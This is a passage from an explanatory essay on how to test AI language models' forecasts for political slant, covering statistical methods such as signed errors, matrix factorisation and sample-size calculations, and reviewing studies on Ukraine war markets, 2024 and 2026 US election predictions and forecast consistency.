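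Cho and Koshiyama's test measures directional bias without using outcomes. They asked 16 models for the probability of a success, such as passing an exam, and separately for the probability of the matching failure. The two answers should add up to 100%, and they define skew as the sum minus 100. Average skew was positive for 14 models, reaching 16.6 points, and negative for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

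Cho and Koshiyama's interpretation of a positive skew as optimism is doubtful. An optimist who rated success ten points too high and failure ten points too low would have a skew of zero. A positive skew means the model tends to overrate whichever outcome the question names, which is closer to the lean towards yes that Spiro found.

Paired questions cannot detect political slant because they only test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. A model that gives a 70% chance of inflation passing 3% and a 30% chance of it not passing 3% is consistent, whether or not 70% is a fair estimate. Testers can still use pairs to check for a bias towards answering yes, even before any question resolves.

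### Charge times bias

The slant formula requires someone to sort the events by political camp. A proposal posted online in 2025 would infer the sorting from the forecasts instead. Its author says that correcting for forecasters' political biases helped win a contest run by IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind the earlier superforecaster tournament.

That contest, described in IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2*, opened in May 2019, lasted nine months and scored 304 questions. Entrants received a continuous stream of individual people's forecasts and tried to produce better ones from it. They competed for shares of $250,000, and the top bonus tier required an improvement of at least 20% on IARPA's baseline. The first-place payment of $69,923 equals the first prize plus a top-tier bonus, so at least one entrant improved on the baseline by that much. IARPA identifies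 the winners only by username, and its results don't separate the effect of correcting bias from that of the winners' other methods. The author's account is therefore a good reason to try the method, but it is weak evidence of how well the method works.

The method assumes that the politically driven part of an error is a product:

error = political charge of the question × bias of the forecaster

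The question "Will it rain in Paris tomorrow?" has a charge near zero, so even a very partisan forecaster makes almost no political error on it. A question about whether inflation will rise under President Trump has a large charge. In the full version, charge and bias are both lists of numbers, one for each dimension of political disagreement. If a question has a charge of 1 on economic policy and 0.5 on foreign policy, and a forecaster's biases on those dimensions are +10 and −4 points, the expected error is 1 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 8 points.

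Nobody observes the charges or biases directly, so the method estimates them from the errors. It puts the errors in a table with one row per question and one column per forecaster, then uses *matrix factorisation* to find the charges and biases whose products come closest to the numbers in the table. The usual technique, singular value decomposition, finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

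For language models, the procedure would look like this:

1. Put the same questions, both contested and neutral, to several models.
2. When the questions resolve, calculate every model's signed errors.
3. Factorise the table of errors to get a charge for each question and a bias for each model.
4. Estimate the charge of a new question from how far apart the models' forecasts for it are.
5. Subtract charge times bias from each model's forecast. This also works on questions that have not resolved yet.

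The proposal's larger aim is to remove the bias from the models. Subtracting a number from a forecast doesn't do that, because the model will still give slanted answers in ordinary conversation. A developer could train the model to produce the corrected forecasts, but would have to check whether the model's prose had changed as well. A warning in the prompt is probably not enough. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell by only 3.6 points, compared with its original skew of 10 points.

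### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers for three models' forecasts under a Republican president. A positive charge means that the event would favour the left. Model A leans 20 points left, Model B leans 10 points left and Model C has no slant.

| Event | Charge | True chance | Model A | Model B | Model C | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in Paris | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | No |
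| Inflation passes 3% | +1 | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% | No |
| Border crossings fall | −1 | 70% | 50% | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| Unemployment rises | +0.5 | 50% | 60% | 55% | 50% | Yes |

On inflation, the signed errors are +60, +50 and +40 points. Even the unslanted Model C has an error of +40, because an event with a 40% chance didn't happen. This luck affects all three models equally and is much larger than the differences between them. If the tester factorised the raw errors, the strongest pattern would mostly show which events had been surprising.

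The tester can remove the luck by subtracting the models' average error from each row. The errors become +10, 0 and −10 on inflation; −10, 0 and +10 on border crossings; +5, 0 and −5 on unemployment; and all zero on rain. They now factorise exactly into biases of +10, 0 and −10 for the models and charges of +1 for inflation, −1 for border crossings, +0.5 for unemployment and 0 for rain.

Subtracting the average error leaves the gaps between the models correct, but it removes their average slant along with the luck, so the estimated biases are wrong. Model B, which leans ten points left, appears neutral, and Model C, which has no slant, appears to lean right. If the tester uses these biases to correct the forecasts, all three models end up at 50% for inflation, which is still ten points too high.

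To find the missing average, the tester needs the original errors and the outcomes. One way is to multiply each of a model's errors by the corresponding charge, add the products and divide by the sum of the squared charges, which is 2.25 here.

| Model | True slant | Estimate from factorisation | Estimate using outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +10 | +40 |
| B | +10 | 0 | +30 |
| C | 0 | −10 | +20 |

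The gaps are correct again, but every estimate is now 20 points too far left. Inflation stayed low and border crossings fell, so the two most politically charged outcomes both favored the right. With only four questions, that much chance is enough to make an unslanted model appear strongly left-leaning.

### What the outcomes add

The example illustrates a general result, which takes one line to derive. If two models forecast the same event, the difference between their signed errors is

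(A's forecast − outcome) − (B's forecast − outcome) = A's forecast − B's forecast

The outcome cancels when testers subtract one model's forecasting error from another's. They can therefore measure how much further left one model leans than the other without waiting for the outcome or choosing a resolution source. They need outcomes only to locate the neutral point.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question on any test, because some of the chance variation in their scores is shared and cancels. In one of the paper's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the estimated gap by a third. With signed errors, all the chance variation from the outcomes cancels, so comparisons between models need relatively few questions. If the gap between two models' forecasts typically varies by 15 points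 from one question to the next, about 70 independent questions are enough to detect an average difference of five points.

A developer can use this to learn whether a new version of its model leans further left than the old one, but not which version is closer to the truth. In the worked example, the forecasts alone don't show whether Model C is neutral and the other two lean left, as a conservative could say, or Model A is neutral and the other two lean right, as a progressive could say.

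A tester could keep luck in the outcomes from affecting the result by measuring a model's slant against superforecasters' predictions or betting odds instead. But the superforecasters or bettors would then define what counts as neutral, and if they lean left, an accurate model will appear to lean right.

### When every model leans the same way

Suppose every available model's forecasts lean ten percentage points to the left. Events will then go the right's way more often than any of the models predicted. A single question can't distinguish this slant from chance, since an event to which every model assigned a low probability may simply have been unlikely. Over many independent events, the chance errors average out and the shared slant remains.

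A high correlation between models' errors does not establish that the models share a political slant. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors and concluded that they behave like a single oracle with some noise. But much of that correlation is automatic, because the errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two models forecast a set of fair coin flips, and each model's forecasts vary randomly around 50%, with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, independently of the other's forecasts and of the outcomes. The variance of each model's errors is 0.25 from the coins plus 0.01 from its own forecasts, and the models share only the part from the coins. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25 ÷ 0.26, or 0.96, even though their forecasts are unrelated.

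Spiro's other arguments for shared bias are more persuasive. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and the companies may adjust them in similar ways afterwards. Spiro also compared the models' average errors by subject with the errors Metaculus's human forecasters made before ChatGPT came out. The correlation was 0.87, which would make sense if the models had picked up their biases from human writing. But that figure comes from only five subject categories and could be due to chance.

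Ten models that all appear to lean left on the same questions provide little more evidence than one, because they are scored against the same outcomes. A run of events that happened to favor the right would make them all appear to lean left. Statistical software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library that compares every pair of models, can correct for the number of comparisons. This makes testers less likely to mistake one model's lucky result for a real difference, but it cannot show whether luck has shifted all the models' results in the same direction.

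### Deciding which direction is left

Factorisation does not attach political labels to its results. In the worked example, charges of 0, −1, +1 and −0.5 with biases of −10, 0 and +10 would fit the table equally well, because reversing the signs of both leaves their products unchanged. Doubling every charge and halving every bias would also leave the products unchanged. Somebody has to read the questions with the largest charges and decide whether the pattern is political and, if so, which direction is left.

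The strongest pattern in the forecasting errors might reflect differences other than political slant, such as how often models say yes or how bold their forecasts are. Optimism is harder to spot. A model that expects good news about jobs and prices under any government will appear to favour whichever party is in power. If all the questions come from one presidency, this can look exactly like a slant towards the president's party.

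The small number of AI models makes the problem worse. The proposal's author recalls that about 500 people took part in the IARPA forecasting experiment, enough to reveal patterns that recur across many individuals. A test of AI might include only a dozen models, several of them versions of one another. With three models, two factors always reproduce the table exactly after subtracting the averages, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the factors mean anything.

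The author also expects bias on one issue to predict bias on others. Views on the war in Ukraine, for example, correlate with views on American domestic politics, so a tester could estimate a model's slant on Ukraine from its answers about domestic politics. This is plausible for people, who tend to adopt their party's positions as a package. It is less certain for a chatbot, whose developer may have trained it to be careful about elections but not about tariffs. A tester could check by estimating each model's bias on one set of topics and seeing whether it predicts the model's errors on another.

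The simple product also doesn't work well near 0% and 100%. A model that leans 20 points against an outcome can't lower its forecast by 20 points if the true chance is 10%. Many of ForecastBench's market questions are even closer to certainty, so most slants would barely show on them. Testers can choose questions with less certain answers, or they can use log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Log odds have no upper or lower limit. But an outcome of 0 or 1 has infinite log odds, so testers would have to estimate the slant with logistic regression instead of subtracting outcomes from forecasts.

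A more transparent design would have people from both parties label which camp each event favours before any model makes a forecast. The testers would drop events on which the labellers disagree, use equal numbers for each camp, and report the slant from the simple formula. They could still run a factorisation to look for patterns the labellers missed, but it would be a poor choice for the main result because they would be interpreting the factors after seeing the models' biases.

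### How many questions it takes

Miller recommends calculating in advance whether a test is large enough to find the effect it is looking for. The usual target is 80% *power*, meaning that a test would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five, while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no effect. The figures below are not from a published study of slant. They come from applying the standard approximation to signed errors:

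number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread of the errors)² ÷ (slant)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. The spread is the standard deviation of the signed errors, and 0.45 is reasonable because it corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.20. For a slant of five points, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2025 ÷ 0.0025, or about 640 questions, half of them favouring each camp. Detecting a slant of ten points takes a quarter as many, or about 160.

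The 200 questions in the first example would therefore be just enough to reliably detect the estimated slant of ten points, which had a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. A test with 100 questions could reliably detect only slants of about 13 points or more.

Detecting the slant from Brier scores would take four times as many questions as detecting it from signed errors, or about 640 for a ten-point slant, even if testers could compare the model with an otherwise identical one that had no slant. The expected difference between the two Brier scores is the square of the slant, while the random variation in that difference is proportional to twice the slant. In practice, testers would not have an unslanted copy.

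Asking the model each question many times helps very little. Miller explains that repetition reduces the noise in a model's answers but not the variation between questions, and in forecasting most of that variation comes from chance in how events turn out. If repeated answers to one question typically vary by ten points, averaging an unlimited number of them would cut the number of questions needed from about 640 to about 605.

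All these figures assume that the questions are independent, and political questions often aren't. One recession can decide the answers to questions about unemployment, the deficit, house prices and the president's approval rating. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for this made the margin of error in Miller's data up to three times as large. A test would need nine times as many questions to offset a threefold increase.

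If questions come in equal groups and the errors within each group have a correlation of r, the number needed rises by a factor of

1 + (questions per group − 1) × r

Errors that lean left count as positive here because they count as positive in the slant estimate. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

| Slant to detect | Independent questions | Groups of 20, correlation 0.1 |
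|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 1,770 | about 5,120 |
| 5 points | about 640 | about 1,840 |
| 10 points | about 160 | about 460 |

Adding more groups still helps, but adding more questions about the same event soon stops helping. If one election influences every question and the correlation is 0.1, any number of questions gives no more information than ten independent ones, which could reliably reveal only a slant of roughly 40 points or more. The correlation can easily be higher. It is 0.36 in the earlier example, where two parties have equal chances of winning and 80% of Party A's hoped-for successes happen if it wins and 20% if it loses. Any number of those questions gives less information than three independent ones. Balancing the questions between the camps doesn't help, because a victory for Party A makes its own successes more likely and its rival's less likely, and both changes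 push the estimated slant in the same direction.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods and varying both the forecast dates and the outcome dates. If a model makes all its forecasts before an election, having some questions resolve after one year and others after two doesn't help, because the same election result affects them all.

Testers can also account for an election directly. Paleka and colleagues say a good forecaster would estimate each probability separately for a Republican and a Democratic victory, then average the two. A tester could ask for both estimates and score only the one for the party that won. In the two-party example, an accurate model would answer 80% and 20%, and its errors would average about zero whoever won. This works for elections because testers know the date and the likely winners in advance. It would not have worked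 for the COVID-19 pandemic, which Paleka and colleagues think affected almost every question about the world, because few testers in 2019 would have thought to ask for a second set of forecasts in case of a pandemic.

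## What studies have found about slant in AI forecasts

No published study appears to have run a full test for political slant, in which models forecast equal numbers of events favouring the left and the right, and researchers compare the forecasts with real outcomes to see whether the errors favour one side. A project called the LLM Election Observatory has collected answers that could be used in such a test. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, it asked chatbots questions such as which party would win the Senate, according to *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026). Nobody seems to have published scores for those answers yet.

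Researchers have run narrower tests, using betting prices, opinion polls, real outcomes or a model's self-consistency as the standard. The choice of standard can determine whether a model looks slanted. From mid-August 2024, betting markets gave Donald Trump a better chance of winning the presidency than poll-based forecasts did, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). A chatbot that agreed with the poll-based forecasts would have looked left-leaning when compared with the markets.

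### The war in Ukraine

In the most detailed test, *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether English-language sources make models overestimate Russian military success in Ukraine. People who want Ukraine to make concessions could cite Russian advances in their favour, though the dispute isn't simply between left and right.

The researchers took 111 markets from the betting site Polymarket, covering January 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 65 asked whether one side would control a particular place by a particular date, and 46 were about diplomacy, including negotiations and sanctions. At about eight dates in the life of each market, models made forecasts for times between six hours and seven days ahead, and the researchers compared these with the market price at those times. They varied what the models could read:

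- **A:** a description of the market and its current price
- **B:** the same, plus a chart of past prices
- **C:** the same as A, plus English-language news
- **D:** the chart, the news, a map of the war and comments by Polymarket traders
- **D-UA:** everything in D, plus Ukrainian military sources

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini had no training data from after the outcomes. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did, and the researchers used it as a control. They collected about 93,000 forecasts in total, all for the same 111 markets, so in most of their tests they treated each market as one observation.

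The table shows by how many percentage points the three models overestimated Russian captures, relative to the market price seven days later.

| Model | Market data only (A) | Full English package (D) | Ukrainian sources added (D-UA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The best-supported finding is that the English package raised the forecasts of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash was small enough to be due to chance. The market price cancels out of each comparison, so the size of the shift doesn't depend on whether the price was accurate.

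When the English package raised the forecast probability of a Russian capture, the change was wrong in 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the model, judged against later market prices. Khandoga and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from coin flips. But 62 of the 65 territorial markets ended in "no", so their prices probably fell more often than they rose, and even random increases would then have been wrong more than half the time. A fairer comparison would be with increases caused by irrelevant text.

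The same downward drift could explain why the control model's upward pushes were wrong 72% of the time, even though it had information about the outcomes. The researchers conclude that the errors come mainly from the text, not from the models' lack of information. That may be true, but if most prices were falling, upward pushes would tend to be wrong whatever information the model had.

In the study's main comparison with real outcomes, Polymarket's own prices overestimated Russian captures by 3.5 points on average. The outcomes are those recorded by the map-makers whose updates settle these markets. The published p-value is below one in ten million, but it treats 382 price observations from only 65 markets as independent. If repeated observations of a market added no information, the margin of error would be about three points either way, and the overestimate would only just be distinguishable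 from zero.

Only three of the 65 markets ended in a capture, so a handful of battles could change the result. If every market counted equally, each additional capture would have lowered the overestimate by about 1.5 points, and three more would have reversed it. Bettors also often overprice unlikely events of any kind. The figure therefore suggests that bettors overestimated Russian advances in these markets during this period, but it gives little reason to think they would do so in another year or war.

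Khandoga and colleagues note that the English package brought the models' average lean to 3.4 points, nearly the same as the market's. However, they measured the models' lean against the market price and the market's lean against real outcomes. If both figures are right, the models overestimated actual captures by closer to seven points.

The squared bias made up only 2% to 9% of the models' squared error. The rest came from errors that went in both directions. A ranking by accuracy would therefore not have shown the lean. Khandoga and colleagues say they studied the bias because it has a direction, which is a good reason when the subject is political. A reader who asks a model about fifty towns will get too bleak or too hopeful a picture of the war, even if each forecast is only slightly off.

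All five conditions also included the current market price, which probably hid part of the models' own lean.

### Whether the news is to blame

The study's summary attributes the loss of accuracy to English news, but the full package also contained a war map and traders' comments. With market data alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 3.5% larger than if it had simply assumed the price would stay the same. Adding news raised this to 5.9%, and the full package raised it to 15.5%. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 12.9%, 16.9% and 19.4%, so news accounted for a larger share of the increase. None of these losses of accuracy remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

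A general lean towards yes could also make a model overestimate captures. The researchers tested this with reversed questions, such as whether Russia would fail to capture a town, and concluded that the wording was not responsible. Results from the diplomatic markets support this conclusion. If reading news simply made every event seem more likely, English sources would probably have made those forecasts worse, but they did not.

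Khandoga and colleagues also found that the models' written reasoning included 60 discussions of what would happen "if Russia succeeds" and none of what would happen "if Ukraine succeeds". Some of this difference probably comes from the questions, because asking whether Russia will capture a town invites discussion of Russian success.

Adding Ukrainian sources lowered every model's lean, but only by 0.1 to 0.3 points. These sources included 16 Telegram channels with a Ukrainian perspective, and the researchers deliberately left out Russian and neutral ones. Adding text that leans the other way can cancel a lean without making the forecasts better informed. Accuracy improved too little to rule out chance, and on diplomatic questions the Ukrainian sources increased both Gemini models' errors by almost 6%.

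One case shows how a model can be badly wrong without favouring anyone. The three models gave probabilities between 91% and 95% that President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before June, while the control model gave 33%. The three models' reasoning was that a papal funeral required a suit, but it did not allow for his refusal to wear suits during the war, which he meant as a political statement.

### Harris, Trump and the polls

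The study closest to American party politics, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, February 2026), checked models' predictions of how voters would view Kamala Harris and Donald Trump against five polls from the 2024 campaign. The predictions came from the dataset for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), a study that put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024.

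Each model had to predict what percentage of voters would rate a candidate favourably or unfavourably in an exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted. All nine model set-ups that gave usable answers about Harris overestimated her favourable share on average. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polling average. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%, although the polls showed opinion almost evenly split. But on 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable.

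The errors for Trump were smaller and had no consistent direction. The models' predictions were typically 5 to 8 points below the results of polls by Quinnipiac and Gallup, but above those of the other three. Web search did not reliably improve the predictions for either candidate.

Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that overestimating Harris "resembles" a left-leaning error, but give three reasons not to read it as ideology:

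- The models were predicting other people's opinions, and may have repeated a skew in their training data without favouring Harris themselves.
- The error was much larger for Harris than for Trump, which suggests that the models had different amounts of information about the two candidates. A uniform ideological lean should have affected both.
- The results depend on which polls serve as the standard.

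The second reason is the strongest. A model that simply favoured Democrats should have underestimated Trump as consistently as it overestimated Harris. But slant here refers to the direction of error, whatever its cause, and only the predictions for Harris fit that definition.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the nine set-ups answered the same two questions, one about each candidate, every day for months, and the models may share sources of error. The result is weak evidence of how the same models would forecast inflation or border crossings.

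The polls seem to postdate the models' training data, since Cen and colleagues used only models released before July 2024 and the earliest of the five polls began on 26 July. But companies updated some of the models during the study, and some set-ups could search the web, so those could have drawn on published polls. The models' old training data may also have made their forecasts less accurate, because Harris became the Democratic candidate only that summer.

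The comparison is also imperfect. The models were predicting what voters would say after the November election, but the polls ran from July to October, and three of the five surveyed all adults rather than just voters. A model could have correctly predicted that opinion would change after the polls. These differences could explain an error of a few points, but are very unlikely to explain one of thirty points.

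Many models refused to predict who would win the election, so Cen and colleagues inferred a prediction from other answers. In a simplified version with two candidates, suppose a model predicts that 80% of Harris voters, 30% of Trump voters and 50% of all voters will choose a particular answer in an exit poll. If Harris's share of the vote is w, then 80w + 30(1 − w) = 50, so w is 40%, which implies a Trump win. A prediction of 60% for all voters would instead put Harris's share at 60% and imply that she wins. The models' answers to some exit-poll questions implied a Harris win and their answers to others a Trump win, so it is hard to say that these models leaned towards predicting either candidate's victory.

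### Forecasts of who would win

In an earlier study, *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) forecast the presidential election by asking a model for each candidate's vote share in every state and using the probabilities it assigned to each possible number. Their paper, dated 4 November 2024, the day before the election, gave Harris a 95% chance of victory and forecast that she would win by 303 electoral votes to 235, but Trump won.

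A single election can't establish a slant. The method was also almost certain to be overconfident, because it multiplied the states' probabilities together as if their results were independent, although an error about one swing state often comes with similar errors about the others. Bradshaw and colleagues noticed that language models generally favoured Democrats in swing states but not in safe ones. Their model also came within half a point of the 2020 state results on average, but those results were already in its training data.

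An informal test of chatbots on the 2026 midterms points the other way. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots in October to read polls, betting odds and Wheeler's own election model before answering. All ten picked the Democrats to win both houses of Congress. Without that material, six picked the Republicans to keep the Senate.

The Democrats won both houses, with 255 to 260 House seats by the early count in Morris (2026), *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. The six wrong answers therefore favoured the Republicans, so chatbots don't always err towards Democrats. The most likely explanation is outdated information, since the Republicans held the Senate and a model without recent polls may predict that they will keep it. When the chatbots had the polls and odds, they mostly showed that they could read them, because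 Polymarket's final price gave the Democrats a 76% chance of taking the Senate. The chatbots also named winners without giving probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

### Tests that need no outcome

Some researchers check whether a model's forecasts obey the rules of probability, which they can do without waiting for events. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) devised ten such checks. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Under another, the chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Like Andrews and Sarkar, they measured a violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model.

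They also compared the forecasts with real outcomes on 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training cutoffs. Models with more violations tended to have worse Brier scores. For the multiplication check, the correlation was 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The check on opposites was a much less reliable predictor of accuracy. Its correlation was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where less consistent models tended to do slightly better.

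Consistency and accuracy may be related partly because stronger models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. A model can also pass several of the consistency checks by answering 50% to every question. The checks are still useful for questions whose answers won't be known for a long time, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 of them for questions that resolve in 2028.

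Like simple paired questions, the more elaborate checks can't detect political slant. Suppose a model forecasts inflation and unemployment under a Republican president:

| Outcome | True chance | Slanted model |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation passes 3% and unemployment rises | 20% | 40% |
| Only inflation passes 3% | 20% | 20% |
| Only unemployment rises | 20% | 20% |
| Neither happens | 40% | 20% |

The model gives a 60% chance to high inflation and a 60% chance to rising unemployment, when the true figure for each is 40%, so it leans 20 points left on both. No consistency check would find a fault, because the model describes a world that is worse than the real one but does so coherently. It puts the chance of rising unemployment given high inflation at two thirds, and two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the chance it gives of both happening.

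Likewise, a committed partisan who has thought hard about the economy may hold more consistent views than an undecided voter, yet be further from the truth.

### What training after the main run can change

Cho and Koshiyama's *OptimismBench* also tests consistency. Its 60 scenarios are invented, so the models' answers can't be compared with a true probability. Of the 16 models, 14 had a positive skew, but only when they had to estimate a probability. When a scenario stated the probability, all the models repeated it correctly.

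Cho and Koshiyama's more informative experiment compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat versions that developers make from them by further training. The two versions have the same structure and the same original training data, so this later stage, called *post-training*, is the likely cause of any difference. The researchers compared eleven pairs:

| Model family | Pairs | Change in skew from base to chat version |
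|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | Down by 5.6 to 16.2 points |
| Llama | 4 | Up by 15.2 to 40.9 points |
| Gemma | 1 | Up by 53.5 points |
| Mistral | 1 | Down by 2.8 points |

If each model were equally likely to go up or down, all five Qwen models would go down one time in 32, and all four Llama models would go up one time in 16. The Llama result is suggestive but wouldn't meet the usual 5% standard. Two of the Llama base models also gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11% of the time.

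These findings show that post-training can change the direction of a model's errors, though they don't measure political slant. A developer who finds a slant in a chatbot therefore can't assume that it came from the news and websites in the original training data.

Results also depend on how testers phrase the question. In a small trial with seven models, Cho and Koshiyama asked how significant the opportunities and risks in a scenario were, and every model rated the opportunities as more significant. When they asked how strongly the models would recommend acting, six of the seven leaned towards caution. A model might therefore overestimate how well a government programme will do and still advise against starting it.

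### Different subjects, different effects of news

Forecasts also vary by subject. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, first released in November 2025, tested four models on 150 questions from betting and forecasting sites. The questions dated from January to July 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, and the standard was how each one actually resolved. There were 25 questions on each of six subjects. The models answered once without news and once with up to ten news extracts from before the question's creation date. These are the shares of correct answers for the three subjects closest to political disputes, first without news and then with it:

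| Model | Politics | Geopolitics | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% → 64% | 84% → 80% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% → 68% | 84% → 80% | 48% → 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% → 68% | 88% → 76% | 40% → 68% |
| GPT-5 | 64% → 72% | 84% → 84% | 56% → 60% |

News helped every model on finance but none on geopolitics. Most of the differences are small, since one question out of 25 is worth four percentage points. The high scores on geopolitics may also reflect easier questions, because dramatic events usually don't happen by the deadline, so a forecaster who always said no might do well.

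The published Brier scores need more caution. GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions (88%) right without news, but its Brier score was 0.40. A score that high is impossible if its stated confidence was the probability of a yes. The penalty is at most 0.25 for each of the 22 correct forecasts and at most 1 for each of the three wrong ones, so the average can't exceed 0.34. The stated confidence was probably sometimes confidence in the chosen answer, so that a confident and correct "no" was scored as a bad mistake.

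One example shows how news can mislead a model on a political subject. A model was asked whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, it correctly answered no, citing precedent and the difficulty of making such a policy. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it changed its answer to yes. Karkar and Chopra call this rumour overweighting. The model may simply have taken the headlines too literally, though an opponent of the tariffs might see an attempt to make the government look reckless.

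The researchers did not label which party each question favoured, so nobody can measure slant from the published data alone. Somebody could add the labels, but by the formula in the previous section, 25 politics questions are only enough to reliably detect a slant of at least about 25 points.

### Evidence from other kinds of bias test

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test with left- and right-coded answers. It tested 20 models on whether particular economic changes raise or lower particular outcomes, and compared their answers with findings from empirical research. On questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets expect different answers, 17 of the 20 models were more accurate when the research supported the interventionist answer. Their mistakes also leaned disproportionately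 towards the interventionist answer, and giving the models an example in the prompt did not remove this lean.

This is better evidence of a consistent direction of error than the Harris study, because it covers many questions and most of the models agree. But it tests knowledge of existing research, so someone who distrusts academic economists can reject it for the same reason they would reject any other answer key. A model could also misjudge the effects of a minimum wage and still forecast next year's unemployment rate well by extrapolating from this year's.

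Inferring a forecasting slant from a political questionnaire would be even riskier. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire on Swiss policy and found the usual agreement with the left. When nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, that lean did not predict their votes. Two of them voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. If a model's stated principles don't predict its votes, they are unlikely to predict its inflation forecasts well.

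Evidence also conflicts on where political leanings come from. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, had base and chat models from seven companies choose between countries in paired scenarios. After post-training, six of the seven models shifted towards the developer's own country or region. Khandoga and colleagues, by contrast, attribute political leanings to the sources a model reads before it answers. Both could be right, since the first study measured preferences between countries and the second measured how forecasts change with the reading material. Asking base and chat versions the same contested questions, with and without news, could separate the two effects.

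## Who still decides what counts as true

Supporters of forecast-based testing think that scoring models against real outcomes would end the argument over whose word to take. Their case is short:

1. Events settle forecasting questions, and people do not.
2. Testers score the model against those events.
3. Therefore nobody has to choose an arbiter.

An examiner's opinion can't change who won an election, and many forecasting questions have answers that nobody disputes. But before a test can produce a score, people have to choose the questions, word them, name a source for each answer, rule on unclear cases and decide how much each question counts. Anyone who makes one of these decisions can influence the result.

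### Choosing the questions

The intelligence agencies that chose the questions for the IARPA tournament wanted to know which methods gave accurate forecasts, so they had little reason to prefer one answer to another. But parties, campaigners and AI companies would all care about the result of a test of political slant.

When the proposal to estimate slant from political charge and bias appeared online in 2025, one critic predicted that some people would resist any question that could embarrass them. The critic used nonsense words in place of real issues to avoid starting a fight about them, but an invented dispute about casinos is easier to follow. Suppose a model has picked up from public text the claim that casinos increase crime, and three people hear that testers want to ask it about crime rates in towns where casinos open.

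- A campaigner opposes casinos because of gambling addiction. She privately doubts that they increase crime, but the model's belief makes it more hostile to casinos, which suits her.
- A traditionalist thinks casinos are wrong whatever their effects. The model already has almost nothing good to say about them, so the question can only make it less hostile. Asking it at all might also suggest to the public that the matter is open.
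- A lobbyist talks about crime but takes money from an online betting company. He doesn't believe his own claim and doesn't want anybody to check it.

All three will oppose the question, and they can avoid giving the real reason by saying that the wording is unfair or the crime figures are unreliable.

The proposal's author replied that removing every question about an issue would not hide a model's bias on it, because biases on different issues are correlated and testers could estimate one from the others. The critic answered that people would then have a reason to attack whole clusters of related questions, and to ally with others who care about a different issue in the same cluster. Every outside faction could then try to influence the people who choose the questions.

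The critic has the stronger argument if the test has consequences. The author's reply depends on a correlation that nobody has shown for chatbots. Even if the correlation exists, few people will accept that a model is biased about casinos because it made errors about something else. The objection is weaker against a test with no official standing. A university can publish its questions without permission, and a campaigner who dislikes them can publish others. The pressure would grow if federal agencies chose which models to buy based on the scores, or if developers trained models on them.

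### Wording and unclear cases

The best evidence of how the wording of forecast questions causes disputes comes from Polymarket, where people lose money over the meaning of a word and so argue about it at length. Polymarket's rulings also matter directly to AI testing, because ForecastBench takes some of its questions from the site.

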